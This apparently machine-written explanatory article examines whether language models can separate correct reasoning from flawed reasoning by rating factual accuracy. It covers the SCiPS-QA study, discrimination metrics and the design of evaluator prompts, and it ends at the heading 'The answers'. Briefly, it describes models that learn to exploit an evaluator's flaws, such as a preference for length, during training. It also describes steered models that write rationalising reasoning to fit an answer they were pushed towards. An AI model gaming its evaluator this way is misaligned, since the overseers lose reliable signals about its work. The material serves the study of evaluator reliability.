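# Can language models tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning by rating its factual accuracy?

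## What does it mean to tell right reasoning from wrong by its facts?

A fact-check rating is a score that a language model gives to a piece of written reasoning for its factual accuracy, here on a scale from 1 to 5. The generator answers a question and writes a reasoning passage, the explanation or chain of steps that supports the answer. The evaluator, also called a verifier or an LLM judge, reads the passage and returns the score. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Anyone who uses this rating to check reasoning assumes that right passages tend to score higher than wrong ones. That assumption can fail, and there are standard ways to test it.

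*Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models can tell right reasoning from wrong by its facts. The researchers assembled 742 difficult yes/no science questions and collected answers with reasoning passages from three OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003. GPT-3.5 Turbo then scored the passages from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo also scored its own passages, which is called self-grading. "Facts" here meant general knowledge of the world, so the evaluators had no source document to check the passages against. An ideal evaluator would give every wrong passage a 1 and every right passage a 5, and neither model came close to that.

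### Why a model does the checking

The main argument for using models as evaluators is the cost of using people. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) still treats human evaluation as the gold standard, but calls it expensive, time-consuming and often impractical. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says organisations have one model audit another out of necessity, because generative systems produce work far faster than people can check it. Reasoning is slower to check than most other text, since the reader has to follow every step and may need to be a specialist.

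Evaluators are also used for tasks that humans could not do fast enough. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, describe two such uses: a system can generate many passages for one question and keep the one with the highest score, or a developer can use the scores as the reward when training a model further. If the evaluator overrates passages with some surface feature, such as length, the model learns to exploit that flaw during training.

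Much of this is unnecessary when a trusted answer exists, because a program or a model can compare the new answer with the trusted one. A fact-check rating is attractive when nobody has an answer key, but the evaluator's job is then harder than in many published tests of LLM judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that ten recent models classified answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect with 96.5% accuracy on average, but each model saw the verified answer next to the one it was judging. An evaluator without the verified answer has to rely on its own knowledge, so the 96.5% is weak evidence of how well it would do.

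According to an analysis of text-generation papers cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

### Three properties in one word

"Correct reasoning" can refer to at least three properties. Factual accuracy means that the individual statements in a passage are true. Logical validity means that each step follows from the steps before it, whether or not those are true. Answer correctness means that the final answer matches the accepted one.

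The correct answer to the question "Is Lake Baikal deeper than Lake Tanganyika?" is yes. Baikal is the deepest lake in the world at 1,642 metres, and Tanganyika is second at 1,470 metres. Tanganyika is longer, however, at 673 kilometres against 636. Suppose a generator writes that Tanganyika is longer than Baikal, that it is therefore deeper, and that the answer is no. The statement about length is true, but the generator is wrong to infer depth from it.

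Logicians have a precise test for that kind of mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The argument from length fails this test, as the two lakes show. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, and soundness is probably the closest match to what most people mean by correct reasoning. Invalid arguments can have any combination of true or false premises and true or false conclusions, as Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* points out.

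Small changes to the lake passage produce most of the combinations that matter here.

| Passage | Supporting statements | Step to the conclusion | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baikal is 1,642 m deep and Tanganyika 1,470 m, so Baikal is deeper. | True | Valid | Right |
| Tanganyika is longer than Baikal, so Tanganyika is deeper. | True | Invalid | Wrong |
| Baikal holds more water than Tanganyika, so Baikal is deeper. | True | Invalid | Right |
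| Baikal is 1,642 m deep and Tanganyika 1,200 m, so Baikal is deeper. | One false | Valid | Right |
| The longer of two lakes is always the deeper, and Tanganyika is longer, so Tanganyika is deeper. | One false | Valid | Wrong |

An evaluator that checked only the supporting statements would give the highest score to the passage that argues from length to depth. It would give a lower score to the passage that gives Tanganyika's depth as 1,200 metres, even though that passage reaches the right answer by a valid step. Lee and Hockenmaier note more generally that a correct answer does not imply correct reasoning.

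The two passages that argue from length make the same mistake, but only one states the assumption that longer lakes are deeper. A fact-checker can catch that sentence because it is false. The other passage leaves the assumption out, so its mistake is a bad inference between true statements. Whether an error shows up as a false fact therefore depends partly on how much the generator writes down.

An evaluator can catch the false statement "Tanganyika is deeper" if the passage states this conclusion and the evaluator can recall the depths of the lakes. But it has then answered the question itself, and the supporting statements have not affected its verdict. The rating matters most on questions that the evaluator could not have answered alone, where the supporting statements may be all it can check. Experiments are needed to measure how often true statements support a wrong answer in practice.

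Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria that researchers apply to reasoning slightly differently, into factuality, validity, coherence (whether earlier steps have supplied what a step needs) and utility (whether a step helps to reach the right answer). A single step can fail on several of these at once. According to their survey, some researchers count a step as valid only if the earlier steps entail it, while others require only that it not contradict them. The inference from a lake's length to its depth meets only the weaker standard, since nothing about the length contradicts a claim about the depth. Factuality also has a narrow sense, in which a statement only has to agree with the material in the question. Bajpai and colleagues used the wider sense, agreement with the world at large.

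If the premises are true and the steps are valid, the conclusion must be true. The generator may still give a wrong answer, because it may write a passage that supports one answer and then give the other. Bajpai and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes did this.

Anyone who tests an evaluator has to decide which of these properties makes a passage "right". Answer correctness is the easiest to check, because it needs only an answer key. The science questions in the 2024 experiment came with accepted answers but no expert-written reasoning, so the experiment had to use answer correctness. By that standard, the passages about water volume and about a 1,200-metre Tanganyika both count as right. An evaluator that judged every fact correctly would therefore still score below perfect.

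### Measuring discrimination

Discrimination is how well an evaluator's scores separate right passages from wrong ones. To measure it, a tester collects right and wrong passages, has the evaluator score them without being told which are which, and compares the two groups' scores.

Suppose the evaluator scores 100 right passages and 100 wrong ones. Of the right passages, 80 score 5, 15 score 4 and 5 score 3. Of the wrong passages, 65 score 5, 20 score 4, 10 score 3 and 5 score 2.

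The simplest comparison is between the mean scores, which are 4.75 for the right passages and 4.45 for the wrong ones. The gap of 0.30 is in the expected direction, but its size is hard to interpret. Suppose another evaluator gave 30 of the right passages a 5, and gave the other 70 and every wrong passage a 4. Its means would be 4.3 and 4.0, which is also a gap of 0.30. But a 5 from this evaluator would prove that the passage is right, while the original evaluator gave 65 wrong passages a 5.

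A user who has to act on the rating needs a cut-off, so a more practical measure is the share of right passages and the share of wrong passages that reach it. In the invented case, the original evaluator accepts 80% of the right passages and 65% of the wrong ones with a cut-off at 5, and 95% and 85% with a cut-off at 4. The difference between the two acceptance rates is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, which is 0 for an evaluator that accepts both kinds equally often and 1 for a perfect one. J is 0.15 with the cut-off at 5 and 0.10 with the cut-off at 4, so the stricter cut-off is better, though it still separates right passages from wrong ones poorly.

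AUROC avoids the choice of a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right passage outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 100 right and 100 wrong passages form 10,000 pairs:

- The right passage scores higher in 3,050 pairs. A right passage with a 5 beats the 35 wrong ones below 5, which gives 80 × 35 = 2,800. Those with a 4 add 15 × 15 = 225, and those with a 3 add 5 × 5 = 25.
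- The scores tie in 5,550 pairs: 80 × 65 = 5,200 at 5, 15 × 20 = 300 at 4 and 5 × 10 = 50 at 3.
- The wrong passage scores higher in the remaining 1,400 pairs.

AUROC is then (3,050 + 2,775) / 10,000, or about 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the acceptance rate for right passages against the rate for wrong ones at every cut-off. Measuring that area gives the same number as counting pairs. More than half of the pairs are ties, nearly all of them between two fives. Ties are the usual way a scale loses information when many passages get the same rating. The evaluator with the same gap in means but no fives for wrong passages has an AUROC of 0.65.

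A low J also distorts comparisons between generators, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show. Let x be the true share of right passages that a generator produces. The share that the evaluator accepts is

accepted share = (acceptance rate for right passages) × x + (acceptance rate for wrong passages) × (1 − x)

With the cut-off at 5, this comes to 0.65 + 0.15x. A generator that is right half the time gets 72.5% of its passages through, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 75.5% through. The 20-point difference in accuracy becomes a 3-point difference in pass rate because it is multiplied by J. An evaluator with a J of 0.15 therefore needs a very large sample to rank two generators with any confidence.

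### Why plain agreement misleads

Many reports give a single figure for an evaluator, the share of its verdicts that are correct. This figure depends on the base rate, the share of test passages that are right. The next table applies the invented evaluator, with its cut-off at 5, to three mixtures of right and wrong passages. The evaluator's discrimination is the same in every row.

| Share of passages that are right | Agreement with the truth | Agreement from accepting everything | Share right among accepted passages |
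|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75.5% | 90% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 55.2% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 10% | 12.0% |

A tester would report 75.5% accuracy for this evaluator if most of the passages were right, but 39.5% if most were wrong. In the first mixture, accepting every passage without an evaluator would give 90% accuracy. The last column shows how useful acceptance is to a user. When 90% of the passages are already right, a score of 5 raises the chance that a given passage is right by less than two percentage points.

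Choosing an evaluator by its agreement with the truth can also mean choosing the worse of two. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that looked for violations in 1,000 items, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless items. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B had the higher agreement, 90% to 85%, because most items were harmless, but Judge A had the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. A judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with the truth on 91.7% of the items, more than either judge.

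Thakur and colleagues found the same problem when they compared thirteen judge models with human markers on trivia answers. Nearly all the judges had high percentage agreement with the humans, but some that agreed more than 90% of the time still gave a model a total score over 10 points away from the human one. They recommend Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) contains similar advice for measuring consistency between judges, since raw agreement can greatly overstate it when one class dominates.

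Collot and colleagues disagree with this remedy when the truth is known. They argue that chance-corrected measures were made for comparing two fallible annotators, and that these measures also change with the base rate. The invented evaluator's Scott's π does change, from about 0.10 when half the passages are right to about −0.28 when a tenth of them are. Scott's π still improves on plain agreement, because an evaluator that accepts everything scores about zero or below. But measures that don't depend on the base rate seem better suited to a test with known answers. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right items accepted and the share of wrong items rejected. It carries the same information as J on a scale from 0 to 1, and is 57.5% for the invented evaluator in every row of the table. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate either, and it uses the whole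 1-to-5 scale.

### Leniency and discrimination

Leniency is a tendency to give high scores to all passages, right or wrong. It is easy to confuse with poor discrimination, because a rater with either problem accepts wrong passages.

An evaluator that gives every right passage a 5 and every wrong passage a 4 is very lenient, and a user who accepts scores of 4 and above will accept every error. Its AUROC is still 1, because raising the cut-off to 5 accepts every right passage and rejects every wrong one. An evaluator that picks its scores at random from 1 to 5 is not lenient, with a mean of 3 for both kinds of passage, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no cut-off will separate right passages from wrong ones. The evaluator with the 80 and 65 fives is both lenient and poor at separating the two. Subtracting a point from all its scores would make it look stricter but leave its AUROC at 0.58.

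Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates sensitivity from criterion. Chen and colleagues apply it to LLM evaluators. Sensitivity is how well the evaluator distinguishes sound work from flawed work, and the criterion is how strong the evidence of a flaw must be before the evaluator rejects the work. A single accuracy score mixes the two, while AUROC measures only sensitivity. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, notes that two models with identical AUROC can have very different criteria and so need different fixes. A badly placed criterion can be fixed with a new threshold, but weak sensitivity requires a more capable model.

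Thakur and colleagues estimated the two quantities separately for their judges, which were given a reference answer. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub> and otherwise labels the answer correct with probability P<sub>+</sub>, the leniency bias. Such a judge accepts right answers at a rate of P<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)P<sub>+</sub> and wrong ones at (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)P<sub>+</sub>. The difference between these rates is Youden's J, which here equals P<sub>c</sub>.

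Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, and JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained for judging, discriminated about equally well, with P<sub>c</sub> values of 0.66 and 0.68. But their leniency biases were 0.99 and 0.19. On these estimates, Llama-2 70B would accept almost every right answer and about a third of the wrong ones, while JudgeLM-7B would accept about 74% of the right answers and 6% of the wrong ones. Most of the other judges tended to answer "correct" when unsure, including GPT-4 Turbo, which had a leniency bias of 0.69.

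Other papers define "leniency" differently, and figures under one definition can't be converted to another. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define it as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances, and they found that it could differ by as much as 56.1 percentage points between models while accuracy hardly changed. By their definition, a judge that made two mistakes in 600 verdicts, both false acceptances, would have a leniency of 100%.

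## How is a 1-to-5 fact-check rating built?

A fact-check rating starts with a prompt, the written instructions given to the evaluator along with the text it has to judge. The tester who writes the prompt decides what else the evaluator sees, what each score means, which qualities the evaluator should ignore, and whether it explains its verdict before giving a number. The tester also decides how to turn the reply into a score. Because testers make these choices differently, two ratings called "factuality" can measure different things.

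Bajpai and colleagues used one of the simplest designs. Their prompt was zero-shot (it had no worked examples) and contained only the reasoning passage and the request for a score.

Later researchers wrote more detailed prompts, each for a different purpose. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the model DeepSeek-V3 to rate step-by-step solutions to maths and science problems, in order to train much smaller models to reproduce its scores. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) altered the internal states of models and used ratings to test whether this made the facts or the logic worse. *ReFact* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to restate facts from a long document while reasoning about it, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate the resulting passages alongside those from other methods.

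| Prompt | What the evaluator sees | Scale | What counts as factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajpai and colleagues | Reasoning passage | 1 to 5 | Agreement with general knowledge |
| Li and colleagues | Question, passage and answer | 1 to 5, with a definition for each level | Correct and supported claims, including arithmetic |
| Lu and colleagues | Question, passage, answer and reference answer | −1, 0 or 1, with a definition for each level | Agreement with verifiable knowledge of the world |
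| Jin and colleagues | Source document, question, passage, answer and reference answer | 1 to 5, with a definition for each level | Claims that the document supports and the answer needs |

### What the evaluator sees

An evaluator given only the passage cannot tell what the passage was meant to show. If the whole passage is "Tanganyika is longer than Baikal", the statement is true and deserves a 5. If the evaluator also has the question, "Which lake is deeper?", it can detect that length is irrelevant. If it has the generator's answer as well, it can detect that the answer is wrong. Each addition makes the rating more useful for catching wrong answers but less purely a measure of factual accuracy.

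Hiding the answer from the evaluator does not always work, because many passages include their own conclusion. Bajpai and colleagues asked their generators for a reason followed by an answer, and showed them an example. In it, the question was whether spacetime is continuous or discrete at the smallest scales, the reasoning described the matter as unsettled, and the answer was "I do not know". A generator that copied this style would reveal its answer in the passage. For a separate rating of how convincing the passages were, Bajpai and colleagues ran the prompt both with and without the answer.

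Li and colleagues showed the evaluator, DeepSeek-V3, the question and the complete response but no reference answer, so it had to check each step itself. One problem asks for the total length of ladder, in inches, that two workers climbed, and the response works through the multiplication to reach 11,880. Checking arithmetic like this is feasible, but a claim about an obscure chemical compound is harder to check.

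Lu and colleagues showed the evaluator the reference answer, but told it to disregard the generator's final answer when scoring the facts. The reference answer can still help with that scoring. One of their questions is whether 91 is a prime number. An evaluator given the correct answer, which is no, can use it to identify as false any claim that 91 has no divisors other than 1 and itself. High agreement with experts under these conditions therefore isn't evidence that the evaluator could have checked the facts unaided.

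Jin and colleagues' prompt includes a source document, which the evaluator must treat as the only source of facts. A true statement therefore counts as unsupported if the document doesn't contain it. This makes checking easier, since the evaluator can compare texts instead of relying on memory. But the rating then measures faithfulness to the document rather than factual accuracy, so a passage that repeats the document's mistakes could score 5.

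### What each score means

If the scores on a scale aren't defined, the evaluator has to decide what a 3 means. Bajpai and colleagues defined only 1 (very little mismatch) and 5 (very high mismatch) in a related prompt that asked how far two passages disagreed. One evaluator might give a passage with a single false statement a 4 and another might give it a 2, even if both spotted the same error. Definitions are meant to remove this kind of difference, which comes from leniency rather than the ability to find mistakes.

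Li and colleagues defined their five levels of factuality roughly as follows:

| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 5 | All claims are correct, and the passage or common knowledge supports them. |
| 4 | There is a minor imprecision, such as a small numerical slip, that leaves the conclusion unchanged. |
| 3 | There are some errors or unsupported claims, but corrections or more evidence might save the answer. |
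| 2 | Several mistakes or serious unsupported claims weaken confidence in the conclusion. |
| 1 | Major errors make the answer wrong. |

The top rating depends only on whether the facts are correct, while every lower rating depends on how the errors affect the conclusion. Suppose one passage gives the depth of Lake Tanganyika as 1,200 metres and another gives it as 1,700 metres, when the true figure is 1,470. The first figure is off by 270 metres, but Baikal, at 1,642 metres, is still the deeper lake, so the passage could get a 4. The second figure is off by only 230 metres, but it makes Tanganyika the deeper lake, so the passage would probably get a 1.

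The worked example in the maths version of the prompt follows the same logic. Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the sample response calculates half of 48 as 20 and the total as 68. The response contains only one division error, but its rating is 1 because that error makes the total wrong.

This rating suits a user who mainly wants to know whether to trust the answer. It is less suitable for studying how factual accuracy relates to answer correctness, because its definitions already connect the two. The definitions also don't clearly cover some passages. For example, a passage with major factual errors that reaches the right answer by luck is too inaccurate for a 4 but doesn't meet the condition for a 1.

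Jin and colleagues connected the rating to the answer even more directly. Their evaluator must first decide whether the generator's answer matches the reference answer. If the answer is correct and the passage supports it with evidence, factuality should typically be 4 or 5, although clear defects such as fabrications or many irrelevant facts can lower the score. The factuality score therefore partly measures answer correctness. Testing the rating by checking whether it separates right answers from wrong ones would be circular, because the evaluator has already seen which answers are right.

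Jin and colleagues also take marks off for irrelevance. One minor irrelevant fact normally limits the score to 4, several limit it to 3, and a mostly irrelevant passage should get 2 or less, even if the document supports every word. For example, the true statement that Baikal holds more water than Tanganyika would lower the factuality score of a passage about depth. These rules favour short passages, which ReFact was designed to produce. With the small model Qwen3-4B, its passages averaged 401 tokens (word pieces) on one set of reading tasks, compared with 969 without the training. ReFact's higher factuality scores therefore probably come partly from this preference for short passages and partly from better use of the document.

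Lu and colleagues use a simpler scale with three levels. A passage gets 1 if all its factual claims are correct, −1 if it contains significant errors or fabrications, and 0 if it has minor inaccuracies, is misleading or mixes correct and incorrect facts. This scale has fewer boundaries to argue over, but a passage with one wrong date and one that is half wrong can both get a 0.

Long definitions can also cause problems. Li and colleagues found their full prompts too complex for models of about 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so for those models they removed the worked example and the written justification and asked only for the score.

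### Rating facts and nothing else

Lu and colleagues told the evaluator to score factual accuracy without regard to logical structure, surface quality or the final answer. In the same prompt, they asked for two other scores on the same three levels: logical consistency, which depends only on whether the reasoning implies the answer, and clarity of structure.

The fact and logic scores together identify the type of failure, which a single rating can't do. Lu and colleagues call a passage sound if both scores are 1. If the facts are wrong but the answer follows from them, they call it a coherent hallucination. If the facts are right but contradict the answer, they call it contradictory reasoning. If the facts are right but the reasoning neither implies nor contradicts the answer, they call it ambiguous logic. The argument from a lake's length to its depth would probably fall into this last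 category, with a 1 for facts and a 0 for logic.

To validate the scores, two human experts rated 120 passages, and Lu and colleagues compared their ratings with those of three evaluators. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The weighting makes a disagreement count in proportion to the square of its size, so confusing −1 with 1 counts four times as much as confusing −1 with 0. For example, suppose experts give 50 passages a 1 and 50 a −1, and an evaluator agrees except on ten of the −1 passages. Kappa is about 0.95 if the evaluator gives those ten a 0, and 0.80 if it gives them a 1.

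| Evaluator | Facts | Logic | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.871 | 0.829 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.869 | 0.656 | 0.557 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.845 | 0.791 | 0.621 |

All three evaluators agreed with the experts more on facts than on any other quality. Qwen3-30B-A3B nearly matched DeepSeek R1 on facts but was far behind it on logic, so a good result on one quality doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

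A kappa of 0.87 is high, but the test was fairly easy. Lu and colleagues left out the passages on which the two experts disagreed, which are likely to be the hardest, but this can't have changed the result much because the experts agreed on more than 94% of the passages for each quality. The choice of passages probably matters more. Two thirds came from models whose internal states Lu and colleagues had pushed towards agreeing or disagreeing. Some of the tasks were as simple as putting two words in alphabetical order, where a false statement might be that "i" comes before "h". Niche science questions are a much harder test of an evaluator's knowledge.

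Agreement with experts also doesn't prove that an evaluator judged each quality separately. If most passages were either good or bad in every respect, an evaluator that scored only its overall impression would still agree with the experts on each quality. A better test would use passages with true facts but bad logic, and vice versa.

One of several reasons to expect some mixing is that the definitions overlap. Li and colleagues wrote separate prompts for factuality and logicality, but both penalise arithmetic errors, so the mistake about Natalia's clips lowers both scores. Jin and colleagues let an irrelevant fact lower the scores for factuality and hallucination control, and sometimes for structure too. Scores built this way will be correlated even if the evaluator follows its instructions perfectly.

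A reference answer can have a similar effect. In *Brittlebench* (2026), scores for different qualities of reasoning were correlated at 0.9 or above. The prompt included the correct answer, which may explain part of the correlation, since an evaluator that can identify a passage as wrong may lower every score for it.

Weak evaluators also define factual errors too broadly. Li and colleagues had a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, rate the correct solution to the ladder problem. It gave the solution a 2 for factuality, while DeepSeek-V3 had given it a 5. Its stated reasons were that the solution omits that one "climb" means a single ascent, and that converting each worker's total to inches separately creates an avoidable risk of mistakes. Both criticisms are about presentation, and neither identifies a false statement.

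Lu and colleagues found a possible cause inside the models. They recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-14B, which are the numbers it computes internally, while it supported or opposed value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They extracted the direction along which these activations varied most, then did the same with true and false claims about the order of letters in the alphabet. The positions of the alphabet claims along the two directions had a correlation of 0.995. The model therefore seems to use much the same internal dimension for "I support this" and "this is true".

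The correlation ranged from 0.74 to nearly 1 across eight models. The directions themselves were less alike, with similarities between 0.38 and 0.80, so the models keep some of the difference. The experiment used single statements, not whole reasoning passages, but it makes a halo effect plausible, in which an evaluator's general approval of a passage raises its accuracy rating. The shared dimension can also reflect a model's own beliefs better than the truth. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, an alphabet claim's position on this dimension predicted the model's own verdict with an AUROC of 0.999 but the correct verdict with only 0.72.

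### Explaining before scoring

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so an explanation can influence a score only if it comes first. Lu and colleagues put one or two sentences of evaluation before each score. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 give its score and then justify it. Jin and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to compare the passage "silently" with the shortest sufficient argument and return only the five scores.

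The case for explaining first is that the evaluator has to look for errors before it chooses a rating. An evaluator that writes "the passage gives Tanganyika's depth as 1,200 metres, but it is 1,470" is unlikely to then give the passage a 5. The order matters less for models such as DeepSeek R1, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they reply.

An explanation written before a score may still be a rationalisation of it, because the model may already lean towards a verdict and write an explanation to match. Lu and colleagues showed that this can happen when models answer questions. They pushed the activations of Qwen2.5-14B along the shared dimension while it judged statements about alphabetical order, and the model wrote reasoning to fit the answer it was pushed towards. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house", for example, it would assert that "i" comes before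 "h". The push changed the answers at least as strongly when the model reasoned first as when it answered first. Lu and colleagues induced this bias artificially, and in models that were answering questions, so the result doesn't show how often evaluators do the same.

An explanation is useful to a human reader whether it comes before or after the rating. Without Qwen3-1.7B's justification, nobody could have known that its rating of 2 for the ladder solution was based on criticisms of the presentation.

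### Turning the reply into a number

The usual method takes the number the evaluator writes. This loses information, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. The evaluator writes "5" whether it gives that token nearly all the probability or only slightly more than "4".

Probability-weighted scoring keeps this information. The method is best known from G-Eval, a 2023 framework for evaluating generated text. If p(k) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to the score k, then

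score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose p(5) = 0.6, p(4) = 0.3 and p(3) = 0.1. The weighted score is 3.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 4.5. For another passage, p(5) might be 0.95 and p(4) 0.05, which gives 4.95. The evaluator would most likely write "5" for both passages, but the second has the higher weighted score. If the evaluator gives some probability to tokens other than the five digits, the tester first has to rescale the digits' probabilities to add up to 1. Lu and colleagues used a similar weighted average for ratings from 0 to 9, to detect small shifts in a model's opinions that whole numbers might have hidden.

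The main benefit for a fact-check rating is that it breaks ties. For the invented evaluator with an AUROC of 0.58, 5,200 of the 10,000 pairs were ties between two fives. Weighted scores would put one passage ahead in nearly all of these pairs. Assuming that the order of the other pairs stays the same, the effect on AUROC depends on how often the right passage comes out ahead:

| Former ties at 5 in which the right passage now scores higher | AUROC |
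|---|---|
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.63 |

Breaking ties helps only if the evaluator is less confident when it gives a five to a wrong passage than to a correct one. If its confidence is unrelated to correctness, the scores look more precise but don't separate correct passages from wrong ones any better. If it is more confident about wrong passages, perhaps because they are written more assertively, weighting makes the rating worse.

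Many commercial models don't give users access to these probabilities. A tester can instead ask for the rating several times and average the results. Ten replies with six fives, three fours and a three also average 4.5. Repetition is useful even when the probabilities are available, if the evaluator writes an explanation before its rating. Once it has written that all the facts are correct, it will usually assign nearly all the probability to a 5, so the rating varies mainly because the explanation differs from one reply to the next.

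Li and colleagues derive the rating from a small model's activations instead of its written reply. They give the model the rating prompt, record its activations at each layer, compress them, and train a simple classifier to predict the score that DeepSeek-V3 gave. They reason that the activations may encode whether a passage is good even if the model can't write a competent review of it. In the ladder example, Qwen3-1.7B wrote a score of 2, but the classifier predicted a factuality score of 5 from its activations.

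However, Li and colleagues treated DeepSeek-V3's scores as the truth, so the classifier can only learn to imitate that model, including any leniency it has. Factuality was the hardest quality to imitate when they tried the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions to a chatbot. They measured F1, which combines how many of the predicted labels were right with how many of the true labels the classifier found. Across four small models, F1 for the exact score was 57% to 65% for fluency but only 23% to 29% for factuality, plausibly because fluency is visible in the text itself, while judging factuality takes knowledge that a small model may lack.

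### Number of levels and stability of scores

More levels allow finer distinctions, but only if the evaluator uses them. The invented evaluator rates few passages below 5, so merging its lower four levels into "less than 5" would reduce the AUROC only from 0.583 to 0.575.

Li and colleagues compared classifiers that used five rating levels with classifiers that used two. For the two-level version, they counted scores of 4 and 5 as high quality and the rest as low, a natural split because 4 is the lowest score that guarantees an unharmed conclusion. When they trained the classifiers on one set of maths problems and tested them on another, F1 for factuality was 17% and 28% with five levels, depending on the training set, and 37% and 62% with two. They concluded that coarse judgements carry over to new material better than fine ones.

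The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because random guessing also scores higher with two levels. Li and colleagues balanced their data so that the five scores were equally common. Random guessing would give an F1 of about 20% with five levels and about 50% with two. In each version, one result was below that baseline and the other only somewhat above it. The experiment also tested how well classifiers reproduce scores, which differs slightly from how well an evaluator assigns them.

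Other results from Lu and colleagues suggest that the choice of scale is not decisive. They had models judge the same value statements twice, once by choosing between support and oppose and once on a scale from 0 to 9. The main internal directions for the two formats correlated at 0.70 or higher in all eight models, which suggests that a model forms a similar judgement in either format. They also had three evaluators rate how far 30 responses agreed or disagreed with a statement, using a seven-level scale. When every level was defined, the evaluators' ratings of the final answers were close to the experts' average (intraclass correlations of 0.84 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement). Seven levels are therefore not too many in themselves, though it is easier to tell whether a text supports a statement than whether its facts are true. DeepSeek R1, the best evaluator for facts, had the lowest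 correlation on this task.

Whether an evaluator gives a passage the same score each time depends first on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so it should give the same passage the same score every time. At a temperature of 1, it picks each score with the probability it assigns to that score. An evaluator with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a 5, a 4 and a 3 would then give the same score twice in a row only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Lu and colleagues ran their evaluators at 0.5, which reduces this variation but does not remove it.

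A temperature of 0 hides an evaluator's uncertainty. If the evaluator gives a 5 a probability of 0.51 and a 4 a probability of 0.49, it will write "5" every time, but a small change in the prompt's wording could turn every 5 into a 4. The probability-weighted score would barely change, moving from just above 4.5 to just below it. Repeating the same prompt at a temperature of 0 is therefore a poor test of stability, and rewording the prompt or changing the worked example reveals more.

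Changing the evaluator can alter the scores far more. When Li and colleagues gave four small models the short version of their factuality prompt on AlpacaEval 2.0, the scores they wrote matched DeepSeek-V3's with an F1 between 0.2% and 20%, no better than guessing among five levels, even though the models had a definition of every score.

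## What happened when GPT models rated science explanations for factual accuracy?

Bajpai and colleagues studied whether people could rely on language models to explain science. Their paper came out in September 2024 and appeared that November at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. Besides having GPT models rate explanations for factual accuracy, they measured how accurately models answered the questions, how much the answers varied, whether an automatic method could detect made-up statements, and how convincing people found the explanations. The OpenAI models they used are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline for later evaluators.

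### The questions

SCiPS-QA is a dataset of 742 yes/no questions. Of these, 510 are closed, meaning the accepted answer is yes or no. The other 232 are open, and the right answer to those is "I do not know".

To get the closed questions, Bajpai and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo passages from Wikipedia and asked it to write extremely challenging yes/no problems with answers. Most of its early questions only tested recall, so they added an instruction to require reasoning. They also checked the answers by hand. One sample question in the prompt is "Can a regular expression represent all possible languages over an alphabet?" A regular expression is a simple kind of search pattern, and the answer is no. The open questions came from Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and a list of open questions in theoretical computer science. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned some of the entries into questions.

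Yes/no questions about science can be ambiguous. Another sample question in the prompt asks whether an efficient method can get within a constant factor of the best solution to an NP-hard optimisation problem, meaning one that nobody knows how to solve both exactly and efficiently. The prompt gives the answer as no, but such approximations exist for some NP-hard problems. One is vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. A simple algorithm always finds a set at most twice as large as the smallest one. A generator that explained this and answered yes would be factually accurate but would get no credit. The question was only a sample, so it doesn't show how many items in the dataset have the same problem.

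It can also be hard to tell whether the right answer is "no" or "I do not know". In the examples given to the generators, the answer to "Is the Universe infinite in spatial extent?" is "I do not know". But the answer to a question about whether the exact mean lifetime of the neutron is known is "no", because that question is about what scientists know. A generator could understand the science in both cases and still choose the wrong option.

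Bajpai and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses of the dataset. Quantum mechanics dominates the physics questions, and some questions are about developments after a model's training data ends.

### The answers

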